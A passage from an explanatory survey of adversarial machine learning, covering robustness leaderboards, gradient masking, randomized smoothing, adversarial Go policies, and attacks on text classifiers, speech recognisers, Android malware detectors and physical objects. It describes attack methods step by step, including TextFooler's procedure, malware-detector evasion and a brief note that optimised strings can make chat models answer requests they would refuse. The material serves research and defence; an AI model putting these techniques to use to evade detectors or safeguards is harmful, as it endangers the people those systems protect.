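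The top scores have changed little since then. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* counted 98 networks in this category, none later than 2024, with an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. The highest AutoAttack score it reports is 75.28%, for MeanSparse, a modified version of Bartoldson's network. RobustBench lists MeanSparse second, at 73.10%. This figure is probably lower because RobustBench reports the lowest accuracy that any sound test has found. On ImageNet, where the leaderboard uses half the budget, the 30 listed networks average 46.69%.

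Robust accuracy figures hold only for the stated perturbation budget. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a smaller network with ten-step adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 46.95% at a budget of 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. A form of adversarial training that requires less computation reached 40.23% at 8/255 but 0% at 16/255.

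Adversarial training can also make a network worse at handling changes it has not trained on. Croce and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 images under heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained ones classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unusually bad case, and they note that adversarial training helps on average across common kinds of image damage.

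### Defences that hid the gradient

A defence can raise a model's measured accuracy just by breaking the attack researchers test it with. The usual cause is gradient masking, where something in the defended model makes the gradient useless to the attacker, but inputs that fool the model still exist.

Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest tenth before passing it to the classifier. Values of 0.47 and 0.48 both become 0.5, so the computed gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to follow. But raising a pixel from 0.44 to 0.46 changes the classifier's input from 0.4 to 0.5. The model is no safer, and here the rounding makes the attacker's change five times larger.

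Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine were said to withstand white-box attacks, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, within the threat model stated in each paper. The other two used adversarial training.

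The researchers repaired the attack in fairly simple ways. When a defence contained a step such as rounding, they ran the model unchanged but computed the gradient as if that step were absent. When a defence changed the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EoT). A few defences passed the image through so many stages that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew without limit, so the researchers rewrote the search in terms of other variables.

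They also listed symptoms of gradient masking. One is that a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack with the same budget, even though the white-box attacker has all the same information and more. Another is that one big step does better than many small ones. A third is that an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the perturbation, which means the search is at fault. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network showed the first symptom when Square Attack fooled it far more often than PGD did.

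After 2018 it became normal for a defence paper to include an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen of the defences they studied. These defences came from leading machine-learning conferences, and most had already been tested with adaptive attacks, but the tests had often used an attack built for an earlier defence or attacked only part of the new one. No single method worked for all thirteen, so the researchers had to study how each defence worked and choose a loss function that suited it.

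Defence papers are hard to evaluate because the people testing a defence usually want it to succeed, and a half-hearted adaptive attack looks much like a thorough one in the write-up.

### A fixed test

Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 so that at least part of the evaluation would not depend on the defender's effort. The tester has no settings to choose, so can't weaken the attacks by choosing poor ones. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, one looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the fourth is Square Attack.

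When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. In the early RobustBench list, four defences from 2019 and 2020, two of them from major conferences, had robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%.

A fixed test can still miss weaknesses. One defence in that list, k-Winners-Take-All, kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, but an attack that Tramèr's group designed for it reduced this to nearly zero. RobustBench therefore accepts only defences whose robustness AutoAttack is likely to measure accurately. These defences must have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation while classifying, though the organisers make an exception for methods with proven guarantees. The organisers also invite outside researchers to submit adaptive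 attacks on the listed models.

Even a careful test gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. In a small example from Croce and colleagues' instructions, a hardened network labelled 46 of 50 test images correctly. Ordinary PGD reduced that number to 29. The first of AutoAttack's attacks left 27 and the second left 26, so the estimate of robust accuracy fell from 58% to 52%. A stronger attack could lower the estimate further but never raise it, because a successful perturbation proves that the network fails on that image.

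Attacks on defended models keep improving. The attack in *Efficient robustness evaluation via constraint relaxation* succeeded more often than AutoAttack on most of the robust models tested and used about 1/38 as many forward passes through the network.

### Recent defences and how well they were tested

In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) added random noise to each image and then smoothed it with an edge-preserving filter, during both training and use. Their best CIFAR-10 network, which also used adversarial training, kept 74.32% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly more than Bartoldson's network, with about 35% as much training computation.

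Because the defence is random, Stalder and colleagues also ran AutoAttack with EoT averaging, which lowered the figure to 73.00%, just below Bartoldson's 73.71%. The drop was larger on a small network, where the noise and filter raised accuracy from 58.28% to 67.24% under the standard test but only to 62.36% with averaging. More than half the apparent gain there came from randomness weakening the attack. They suspect that the filter also masks gradients to some extent, and some improvement remained under a further attack they wrote to get round this. The saving in computation looks real, but the defence doesn't beat the leaderboard's leader under the stronger test.

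The defence in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) replaces a network's final layer with one that compares the image's internal representation with typical examples of each category. The comparison depends partly on which category the original layer picks, and that choice can switch abruptly after a tiny change to the image. Wang warned that standard attacks would therefore make the defence look stronger than it is, and built a test that creates adversarial images using several smoother stand-ins for the defended model, including the original network.

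*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) trained a detector to recognise adversarial inputs from the pattern of activity they cause inside a network. On CIFAR-10, it was more than 96% accurate against each of six standard attacks. But none of the attacks took the detector into account, and the experiments allowed changes of up to 0.3 per colour value, nearly ten times the usual limit. The results show that the detector can separate these attacks from ordinary images, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows it is there. The evaluations that Athalye's and Tramèr's groups overturned had the same gap.

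### Automating the attack

Writing a good adaptive attack takes an expert days or weeks, so outsiders never write one for most published defences. Software can do parts of the job. *Auto-ART* (2026) checks a model for gradient masking before attacking it, partly by comparing the results of white-box and black-box attacks, and then tests it under several norms. Its trial covered ten RobustBench networks with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%. Automatic checks can catch known mistakes, but a person still has to work out how to attack an unfamiliar design.

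*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break published defences for image classifiers. Agents built on language models were given each defence's original code and asked for adversarial images that defeated it. They also attacked a set of simplified defences, written clearly as exercises. The agent that did best on the exercises broke 75% of them but only 13% of the real defences. An agent using a stronger model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences.

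The gap suggests that much of the difficulty came from untidy research code rather than from the idea behind the attack. Language models have become far better at programming since early 2025, so the 21% is best treated as a minimum. If agents become reliable at this, they could mainly benefit people who write defences, who could test their work against attacks before publishing it. An agent's failure to break a defence still wouldn't prove that the defence is robust, for the same reason that AutoAttack's failure doesn't.

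### A guarantee from random noise

Randomized smoothing is the best-known way to prove that no perturbation within a budget can change a large classifier's output. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out the exact size of its guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

The method makes many copies of the input image and adds independent random noise to every brightness value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels all the copies, and the system outputs the most common label. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets that label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation with an L2 norm below

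R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can change the output. As before, Φ⁻¹ turns a share of a standard bell curve into a point on it.

Take σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28, so

R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64

The guarantee works because perturbing the image shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new distributions of copies mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much, whatever the classifier. In the worst case, a perturbation of size d lowers the winner's share from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For d = 0.32, the winner still has at least 74% of the votes. At d = 0.64, the winner and runner-up could each have 50%, so the guarantee ends there.

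The guarantee in this example covers even attacks that have not been invented yet, but only if the change to the image has an L2 norm below 0.64. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, well above that limit. In L∞ terms, the guarantee covers changes of only about 3 brightness steps per value on a CIFAR-10 image, and less than half a step on a 224-by-224-pixel one. It does not cover a bright sticker or a rotated picture, which change many values by large amounts.

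The guarantee is also only that the label won't change, so if the system labels the original image of a dog as an ostrich, it will do the same throughout the radius. The guarantee applies only to the result of the vote, so an operator who runs the classifier once to save time doesn't get it.

The exact values of pA and pB are unknown, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, accepting a 0.1% chance that a given certificate was wrong. Even if every copy gets the same label, a sample of that size can't certify a radius above about 3.8σ. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, their system classified 49% of images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5.

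### What more computation buys

Much of the progress on the leaderboard has come from larger networks and more training images. Stalder and colleagues fitted a line to earlier published results on CIFAR-10 and found that each tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a rise of about 4.2 percentage points in robust accuracy.

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to find out where this would end. They trained networks of eight sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted the loss under attack to a formula. For perfect synthetic images, it simplifies to

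L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. In terms of accuracy, that leaves a ceiling of about 90%. Even with unlimited data, they estimated that getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times the scale of their largest run.

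Part of the ceiling on robust accuracy appears to come from the test images themselves. Three members of the research team also misclassified many of the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. The researchers judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Some convincingly showed something else, such as a horse that now looked like another animal. Without those 727 images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49%.

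The study had only three participants, all of whom knew its purpose, and an extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude could easily be wrong. But the finding about altered images usefully corrects the usual assumption that a change within 8/255 leaves the picture's meaning intact, since such changes sometimes alter it when the target is a hardened network.

Newer work has examined other uses of computation. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) studied vision-language models that do extra computation before answering. The extra computation did little to protect a lightly hardened model under the initial attack budget, but helped noticeably when that budget was reduced to 16/255. With text classifiers, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much adversarial training it took to bring an attack's success rate down to 10%. Larger models needed less of it relative to the computation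 used in their original training. When the adversarial training used a weaker attack, no model of any size reached the 10% target.

### Skill without robustness in Go

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than the best people, is strong evidence that a system can be very good at its task and still make absurd mistakes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. During training, the second program could query KataGo's network to see how it would respond. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

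The adversary that beats the Go program KataGo plays badly enough that amateurs can beat it. It leads KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attack has no perturbation budget, since every move is legal and the input is the board position those moves produce. The same strategy also worked on other leading Go programs, and a team member learned to win with it without a computer's help.

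Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first two used adversarial training. KataGo's developers had already trained it on positions of this kind that people had constructed, and the researchers ran repeated rounds in which they trained a new adversary and then trained KataGo against it. The third defence was a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained adversaries won most of their games against each of the three. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

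KataGo's continued vulnerability is discouraging because its defenders knew the weakness, could generate unlimited examples of it and were working in a game with exact rules, yet the program learned to resist only particular versions of the attack. Still, each adversary needed a great deal of access to its target and training against it, and an ordinary opponent would be very unlikely to stumble on these positions. KataGo's failures show that even high average performance is a poor guide to performance against someone who is looking for mistakes.

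### Whether research rewards attacks

Defences might also lag because researchers have less reason to work on them. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Among papers from security conferences the ratio was 2.10 to 1, and at the computer-vision conference ECCV it was 17 to 1. Some general machine-learning conferences had more papers on defences than on attacks, including NeurIPS, where the ratio was 0.82 to 1.

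Zhang gives several reasons why attacks may be easier to publish than defences. An attack paper has to show only that one system fails under some conditions, while readers expect a defence to work across models and datasets and against attackers who adapt. A later paper can also overturn a defence, as happened to the thirteen that Tramèr broke. Companies may use defences they never describe in public, which would make the published record more one-sided than actual practice.

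The counts are only rough evidence of a bias. The most lopsided of the 16 reviews, at more than 34 to 1, was Suya and colleagues' survey of black-box attacks, which cites attack papers because they are its subject. Zhang also considers the objection that a field which doesn't yet understand its threats should be studying attacks. The history of image classifiers gives some support to this objection, because for several years the main problem with research on defences was a lack of competent attacks to test them. It might be better to reform the difference in standards than the ratio, for instance by giving as much credit for a thorough outside test that a defence survives as for one that breaks it.

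## Experiments on text, sound and program files

Most of the attacks so far depend on changing brightness values in an image by small amounts. Text can't be changed this way, because no word lies halfway between "film" and "movie". An attacker can nudge the numbers in a sound recording, but the result has to sound natural and may have to work through a microphone. An altered program still has to run, and a single wrong instruction can stop it.

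### Feature space and problem space

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) provides a common way to describe attacks on all these kinds of input. It distinguishes the real objects, such as apps, recordings and messages (the problem space), from the lists of numbers that a model computes from them (the feature space). For example, a malware detector might turn an Android app into a list with a 1 for each permission the app requests and a 0 for each one it doesn't.

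Gradient methods work on an app's list of features. An attacker may learn from them that changing a certain 0 to a 1 would make the app look harmless, but the attacker still has to build a working app with the changed list, and there may not be one. This is hardly a problem for images, because an attacker can set each pixel independently. Pierazzi and colleagues proved that the existence of an attack in feature space is necessary but not sufficient for an attack on the real object.

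One obstacle is that changes to a real object have side effects. Suppose a detector adds up a weight for each feature and flags any app that scores above zero. An app scores 0.8, and the attacker wants to add a feature with a weight of −1.0, which would bring the score to −0.2. But the code that provides this feature needs other code to work, which brings in two more features with weights of 0.3 and 0.1. The score is now 0.2, and the detector still flags the app. In symbols, the new app has the features

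x + δ + η

where x is the original list, δ is the change the attacker wanted and η is the side effects. For software, an attacker usually can't calculate η exactly in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues argue that anyone designing such an attack should state four constraints:

- Available transformations are the changes the attacker can make, such as adding code but not removing it.
- Preserved meaning covers what must stay the same, such as what a program does. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so researchers have to rely on a set of tests.
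- Plausibility means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives ordinary processing, such as image compression, noise filtering or the removal of unused code.

The table shows how they apply these constraints to four attacks, the last of which is their own.

| Constraint | Photograph | Text | Speech | Android app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
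| Available transformations | Change pixels, in whole brightness levels | Change characters or words | Add noise | Add code |
| Preserved meaning | Small perturbation | Lookalike characters, words of similar meaning | Noise much quieter than the speech | Added code never runs |
| Plausibility | Change too small to see | Few edits, checked with readers | Noise resembles faint background hiss | Code comes from real apps |
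| Preprocessing it survives | None considered | None considered | Random noise, MP3 compression | Removal of redundant code |

### Android apps that have to keep working

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their attack on a collection of about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, including 17,625 malicious ones. They targeted DREBIN, a linear malware detector, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. The simulated attacker knew everything about both detectors. The attack software added code from harmless apps to each malicious app that the detector had caught, usually in less than 100 seconds per app.

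Both detectors then classified every successfully altered app as harmless. Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, but this gave little protection because there was no limit on the number of changes. The earlier evaluation of Sec-SVM had measured robustness by counting changed features, and therefore overestimated it.

The 100% success rate excludes apps that crashed the code-editing software. The researchers checked only that altered apps would install and start, and relied on the attack's design to preserve everything else.

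Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) tested those assumptions in *DroidBreaker*. When they ran the original code on 100 malicious apps, it built only four altered apps against DREBIN, none of which ran properly, and none against Sec-SVM. They traced the failures to faults in the implementation and made two repairs. The repaired attack evaded both detectors every time, and none of the 50 altered apps they ran crashed. But only 32 of the 50 still made the same calls to the operating system as before, according to the paper's results table (the text says 38).

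The retest also revealed large side effects. The original method was expected to change an average of 5.0 features per app to evade DREBIN, but the finished apps differed in 20.7. Scano and colleagues' own attack makes much smaller edits and needed to change only one feature on average. Of 50 apps it produced, 46 passed the same behaviour test.

An accurate evasion rate can still exaggerate the threat if it counts altered programs that no longer work. After 40 queries per app, an earlier black-box attack evaded DREBIN 84% of the time, but Scano and colleagues estimate that only 48% of attempts produced an app that evaded it and still worked. Some recent studies don't build altered programs. For example, Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues altered only the feature values when they tested their NeuroTrace detector on malware classifiers, so their test doesn't show whether working programs with those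 values exist.

### Swapping characters

Text is easier to edit than software, but the attacker still has to choose among whole characters or words. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use gradients for this. Their target was a network that read news reports one character at a time and sorted them into four topics. Such a network represents each character as a list with a 1 in the place for that character and 0s everywhere else, so replacing "d" with "P" moves the 1 from one place to another. The gradient has an entry for every possible character at every position, including characters that aren't in the text. This gives a quick estimate of what a swap would do:

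change in loss ≈ entry for the new character − entry for the old one

If the gradient's entries at some position are 1.1 for "P" and 0.2 for "d", replacing "d" with "P" should raise the loss by about 0.9. A single gradient computation can rank every possible swap in the text, but only approximately, because the gradient describes very small changes and a swap is a large one. HotFlip therefore follows several promising sequences of swaps at once and recomputes the gradient after each step.

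In one HotFlip example, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a report about the 100th birthday of Soweto, a South African township, changed the network's label from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Science/Technology", with 95%. The attack succeeded on 98.16% of the test reports. The edits had little effect on people, whose median accuracy in sorting the reports fell from 87.49% to 85.71%. Adversarial training with such edits reduced the attack's success rate to 69.32% and slightly improved the network's accuracy on unaltered reports.

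Misspellings are a weak attack under the fourth constraint, since a spelling checker can often undo them. Whole-word swaps avoid that problem but are more likely to change the meaning. If an attacker replaces "good" with "bad" in a film review, the classifier should change its answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues required swapped words to have similar meanings and the same part of speech. With one or two swaps per review, they misled a sentiment classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly.

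### Swapping words for synonyms

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, had far more success with TextFooler, an attack that replaces as many words as it needs to. It uses only the scores the target returns:

1. Delete each word in turn and see how far the score for the correct label falls. This shows which words matter most.
2. Take the most important word and list up to 50 words with similar embeddings. Keep those that are the same part of speech.
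3. Try each one in the sentence, and discard any that change the sentence's overall embedding too much.
4. If any remaining word changes the label, use the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. Otherwise, use the one that lowers the score most and go on to the next important word.

One example from the TextFooler experiments is a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier labelled the review positive.

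The strongest model they attacked was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that the researchers trained further for each task. TextFooler cut its accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing an average of 16.7% of the words, with 166 queries per review. On longer reviews from the film site IMDB, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% with only 6.1% of the words changed, but the attack needed 1,134 queries per review. The attack depended on choosing which words to replace, since replacing the same share of words at random positions in the short reviews lowered BERT's accuracy only to 68.3%.

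### Whether readers think the meaning has changed

These success rates count only if the altered text still deserves its original label. Jin and colleagues asked two judges about each of 100 altered film reviews and got encouraging answers. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, suspected that this was partly due to the wording of the question, because people tend to call two long texts "similar" when only a few words differ, so they asked directly whether the changes preserved the meaning. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a larger survey, in which 378 people judged reviews altered by nine attacks. The table compares the results for TextFooler.

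| Study | What people had to judge | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Whether the review is positive or negative | 92% agreement between original and altered reviews |
| Jin and colleagues | Whether the two texts are similar | 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Whether the changes preserve the meaning | 3.28 out of 5, where 4 means "agree" |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Whether the review is positive or negative | 85.9% correct, against 88.8% for unaltered reviews |

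The results can be reconciled, because a clumsy synonym can change what a sentence says without turning a bad review into a good one. TextFooler's swaps mostly preserved the sentiment, which was all the classifier had to judge, but often changed the exact meaning. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reports even lower ratings for individual word swaps, with fewer than a quarter of TextFooler's rated better than "somewhat agree".

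Other attacks did worse. People labelled 71.9% of the altered reviews correctly across all nine attacks, but only 55.4% for two of them. That is barely better than guessing, so many of those two attacks' apparent successes were probably reviews that no longer had a clear right answer. People also judged 60.3% of the altered texts to be the work of a computer.

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's rules until its word swaps came closer to what people would accept, and its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Most of the reported successes had therefore depended on loose rules. In one that had not, BERT correctly classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but classified it as positive when "film" was changed to "films". In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), volunteers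 who could see the classifier's response to each edit also found many swaps that fooled it while preserving the meaning. Their texts read no more naturally than those of the best algorithms, but the volunteers needed far fewer tries.

How natural adversarial text must be depends on who will read it. A phishing email has to convince its recipient. Morris and colleagues give the opposite example of an illegally shared document, whose readers know that someone has altered it and don't mind as long as the content is intact.

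### An image classifier and a spam filter compared

Hummel and colleagues included a text experiment in their 2026 teaching study, alongside the FGSM and PGD attacks on handwritten digits. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to recognise spam text messages, and it classified 98.75% of 558 test messages correctly. They then made a fixed series of edits to a few spam messages, replacing some letters with digits, as in "netw0rk", adding spaces and putting a polite phrase at the end.

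None of the spam messages the researchers show became "not spam", and most of the scores hardly changed. The filter missed one message in its original form but caught it once the letters had changed. When the researchers added a step that cleaned up the text first, the filter missed that message again. PGD, by contrast, left the digit classifier with only 32% accuracy at a budget of 0.15. Rounding the attacked images to 16 brightness levels raised this only to 47%, even though the attack had not taken that defence into account.

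The experiment can't show that text classifiers are more robust than image classifiers. PGD used the digit classifier's gradients to search for the most damaging change, while the text edits did not adapt to the spam filter. They are closer to the random noise that image classifiers also withstand. TextFooler, which does adapt to its target, defeated a larger model from the same family as the spam filter. Small studies like this one can check that a known attack works as described and show that a few failed edits are weak evidence of robustness. A fair comparison would need an optimised text attack and many more messages.

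BERT and DistilBERT are also much smaller than today's large language models, so these results may not apply to them. Attackers can optimise strings of text that get chat models to answer requests they would normally refuse, and *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) reports that such strings can also work as sound.

### Making speech software hear another sentence

Sound is closer to images than to text, because a digital recording is a long list of numbers that an attacker can change slightly. But the output is harder to control, because a speech recogniser produces a whole sentence. An attacker gains little from a single misspelt word, so Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, tried to make Mozilla's open speech recogniser DeepSpeech transcribe a recording as any sentence they chose.

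DeepSpeech divides each second of sound into 50 frames and gives a probability for every character in each frame, including a blank. To get the text, it merges repeated characters and then removes the blanks. With "–" for a blank, "hhe–ll–lo" becomes "hello". Many different sequences produce the same sentence, so the loss has to count them all:

loss = −ln(total probability of every sequence that gives the target sentence)

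If the target is just the letter "a" and the recording has two frames, the sequences "aa", "a–" and "–a" all give the right text, where "–" is a blank. If each frame has a 10% probability of "a" and 90% of a blank, the total probability of these sequences is 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.19, and the loss is 1.66. If the attacker raises the probability of "a" to 60% in both frames, with 40% for a blank, the total becomes 0.84 and the loss falls to 0.17.

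The attack lowers this loss while keeping the added noise quiet. Whenever it reaches the target sentence, it reduces the permitted volume and continues until it can't find a quieter solution. Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings and chose ten wrong sentences for each. The attack produced the exact sentence every time. On average, the noise was 31 decibels below the speech, so its peak was about 3% as high as the speech's. Each attack took about an hour on a graphics card of the time.

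Added noise could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as sentences, which took louder noise, or transcribe nothing when someone was speaking, which took quieter noise. A single FGSM step could cause errors but could not produce a chosen sentence. The loss fell at first and then levelled off, so for this network the linear explanation of adversarial inputs applies only to very small changes.

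Random noise too faint to affect the transcription of ordinary speech was enough to undo their attack. They could make the attack survive MP3 compression, but only by making the perturbation about 15 decibels louder. None of their recordings worked when played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone.

### Newer speech models

Carlini and Wagner left open whether such attacks would transfer between models and whether one perturbation could work on many recordings. Researchers have since found examples of both, at least for attacks that only disrupt the transcript. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), speech altered using the small version of OpenAI's Whisper produced a word error rate of 52.96% on the large version, or roughly one error for every two words spoken. The attack changes features of the speech and rebuilds the sound from them. Automatic measures of sound quality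 stayed close to those for the original recordings.

Most attacks on speech recognisers still need a separate perturbation for each recording, according to *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025). One exception it describes is a short clip that an attacker can put before almost any recording to stop Whisper from transcribing it. The clip only has to make Whisper output its end-of-transcript token first.

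A model that draws on several sources of information can still be misled through one of them. *SoundBreak* (2026) attacked a model that uses a video's picture and sound to answer written questions about it. Changing only the sound cut the model's accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9%.

### Playing the attack through the air

A recording changes on its way from a loudspeaker to a microphone. Both devices weaken some frequencies, the walls add echoes, and the recogniser may divide the sound into frames at different points. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, simulated these changes while optimising the adversarial noise, using more than 700 virtual rooms. He also penalised any noise loud enough to hear over the original recording, accounting for how a loud tone hides quieter ones close to it in pitch.

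He then played each attack ten times through a portable speaker and recorded it on a laptop. The best version produced the exact target sentence in four of the ten attempts, and on average 9% of the words were wrong. No attempt succeeded without the simulated rooms. Surprisingly, the attacks with the penalty for audible noise worked better than those without it. They also took longer to compute (11.5 hours instead of one for the best version), so the extra optimisation may explain part of the improvement.

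Listeners could still hear the noise, and computing time grew so quickly with the penalty that Protopopov gave up trying to hide it completely. The 40% success rate is a rough figure because the test used one speaker, one laptop and ten attempts per version. The experiment shows that a targeted attack can work over the air, but this one needed full access to the model and hours of preparation.

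## Trials with physical objects

Protopopov's attack on speech software worked through the air only after he had simulated hundreds of rooms. Attacks on cameras face the same difficulty, because an attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign controls only the sign and can't set every pixel the classifier receives, as they could by editing an image file.

### Why a perturbation may not survive the camera

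*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the obstacles to attacking a car's camera. The camera's distance and angle from the object change as the car moves, and light and weather vary. The attacker can't repaint the background, which a digital perturbation usually alters along with the object. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and a sensor may not register very faint differences.

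*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) measured how much printing distorts a perturbation. The paper's digital attack on face recognition changed each pixel of a face by an average of 1.7 brightness levels. Printing and scanning a perturbation changed it by an average of 22.9 levels, more than 13 times as much.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio showed in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) that some perturbations survive anyway. They had full access to Inception v3, the network Carlini and Wagner used in their ImageNet comparison. They printed ordinary and adversarial photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and used software to crop and straighten each picture. Each test used 102 randomly chosen images. The table gives the network's accuracy for a budget of 16 brightness levels and, in the last column, the share of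 successful attacks that printing and photographing undid.

| Attack | Adversarial files | Photos of adversarial prints | Photos of ordinary prints | Attacks undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Iterative FGSM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Iterative, aimed at the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The attack that worked best on image files was the least effective after the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that its many small steps produce subtle perturbations, which are easier to destroy. Even when they used only images that the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence, printing and photographing undid 87.5% of the attacks aimed at the least likely label.

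They took all these photographs indoors, with the phone pointing almost straight at the page. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the set-up with six images, and printing destroyed the perturbations from both FGSM and projected gradient descent. Attacks that included the printer and camera in the optimisation, by computing their loss from the network's output on the photographed prints, often reduced accuracy to zero.

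### Optimising over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed expectation over transformation (EoT) for this purpose, before Athalye's group used it against randomised defences. Instead of optimising one image, the attacker optimises the average result over many simulated views of it:

max over x′ of the average over t of [ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

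Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of brightness or added noise, and P is the probability the classifier assigns to the target label. The second term penalises visible changes, where d measures the colour difference between the altered and original objects in the same view and λ sets the weight of that difference. At each step, the attack samples new views, computes the gradient through each and moves in the direction of the average gradient.

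Suppose one perturbation gives "rifle" a probability of 0.99 from the front but 0.05 from either side, while another gives 0.60 from all three views. An attack optimized only for the front view selects the first. EoT uses the average log-probability across the views, which is −2.00 for the first and −0.51 for the second, so it selects the second if both are equally visible.

For a solid object, the attacker optimises the colours on its surface. Each pixel in a simulated view is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so software can compute gradients with respect to those colours. Athalye and colleagues simulated every rotation, a range of lighting and the colour errors of a 3D printer. They then printed a turtle and a baseball, each designed to be misclassified as a randomly chosen target label, and photographed each object 100 times while moving around it.

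| Object and target | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Inception v3 had classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. The altered prints show that an object can mislead a network from most angles, but the trial covered only two objects and one network, to which the attackers had full access. EoT does not guarantee that an attack will work from views outside the simulated range, and widening that range generally requires a more visible perturbation.

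### Adversarial patches

An attacker who doesn't need to hide the change can drop the limit on its size. An adversarial patch replaces a small area of the scene with any colours at all and leaves the rest alone. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, used a version of EoT to make one patch for many scenes:

max over p of the average over x, l and t of log P(target | A(p, x, l, t))

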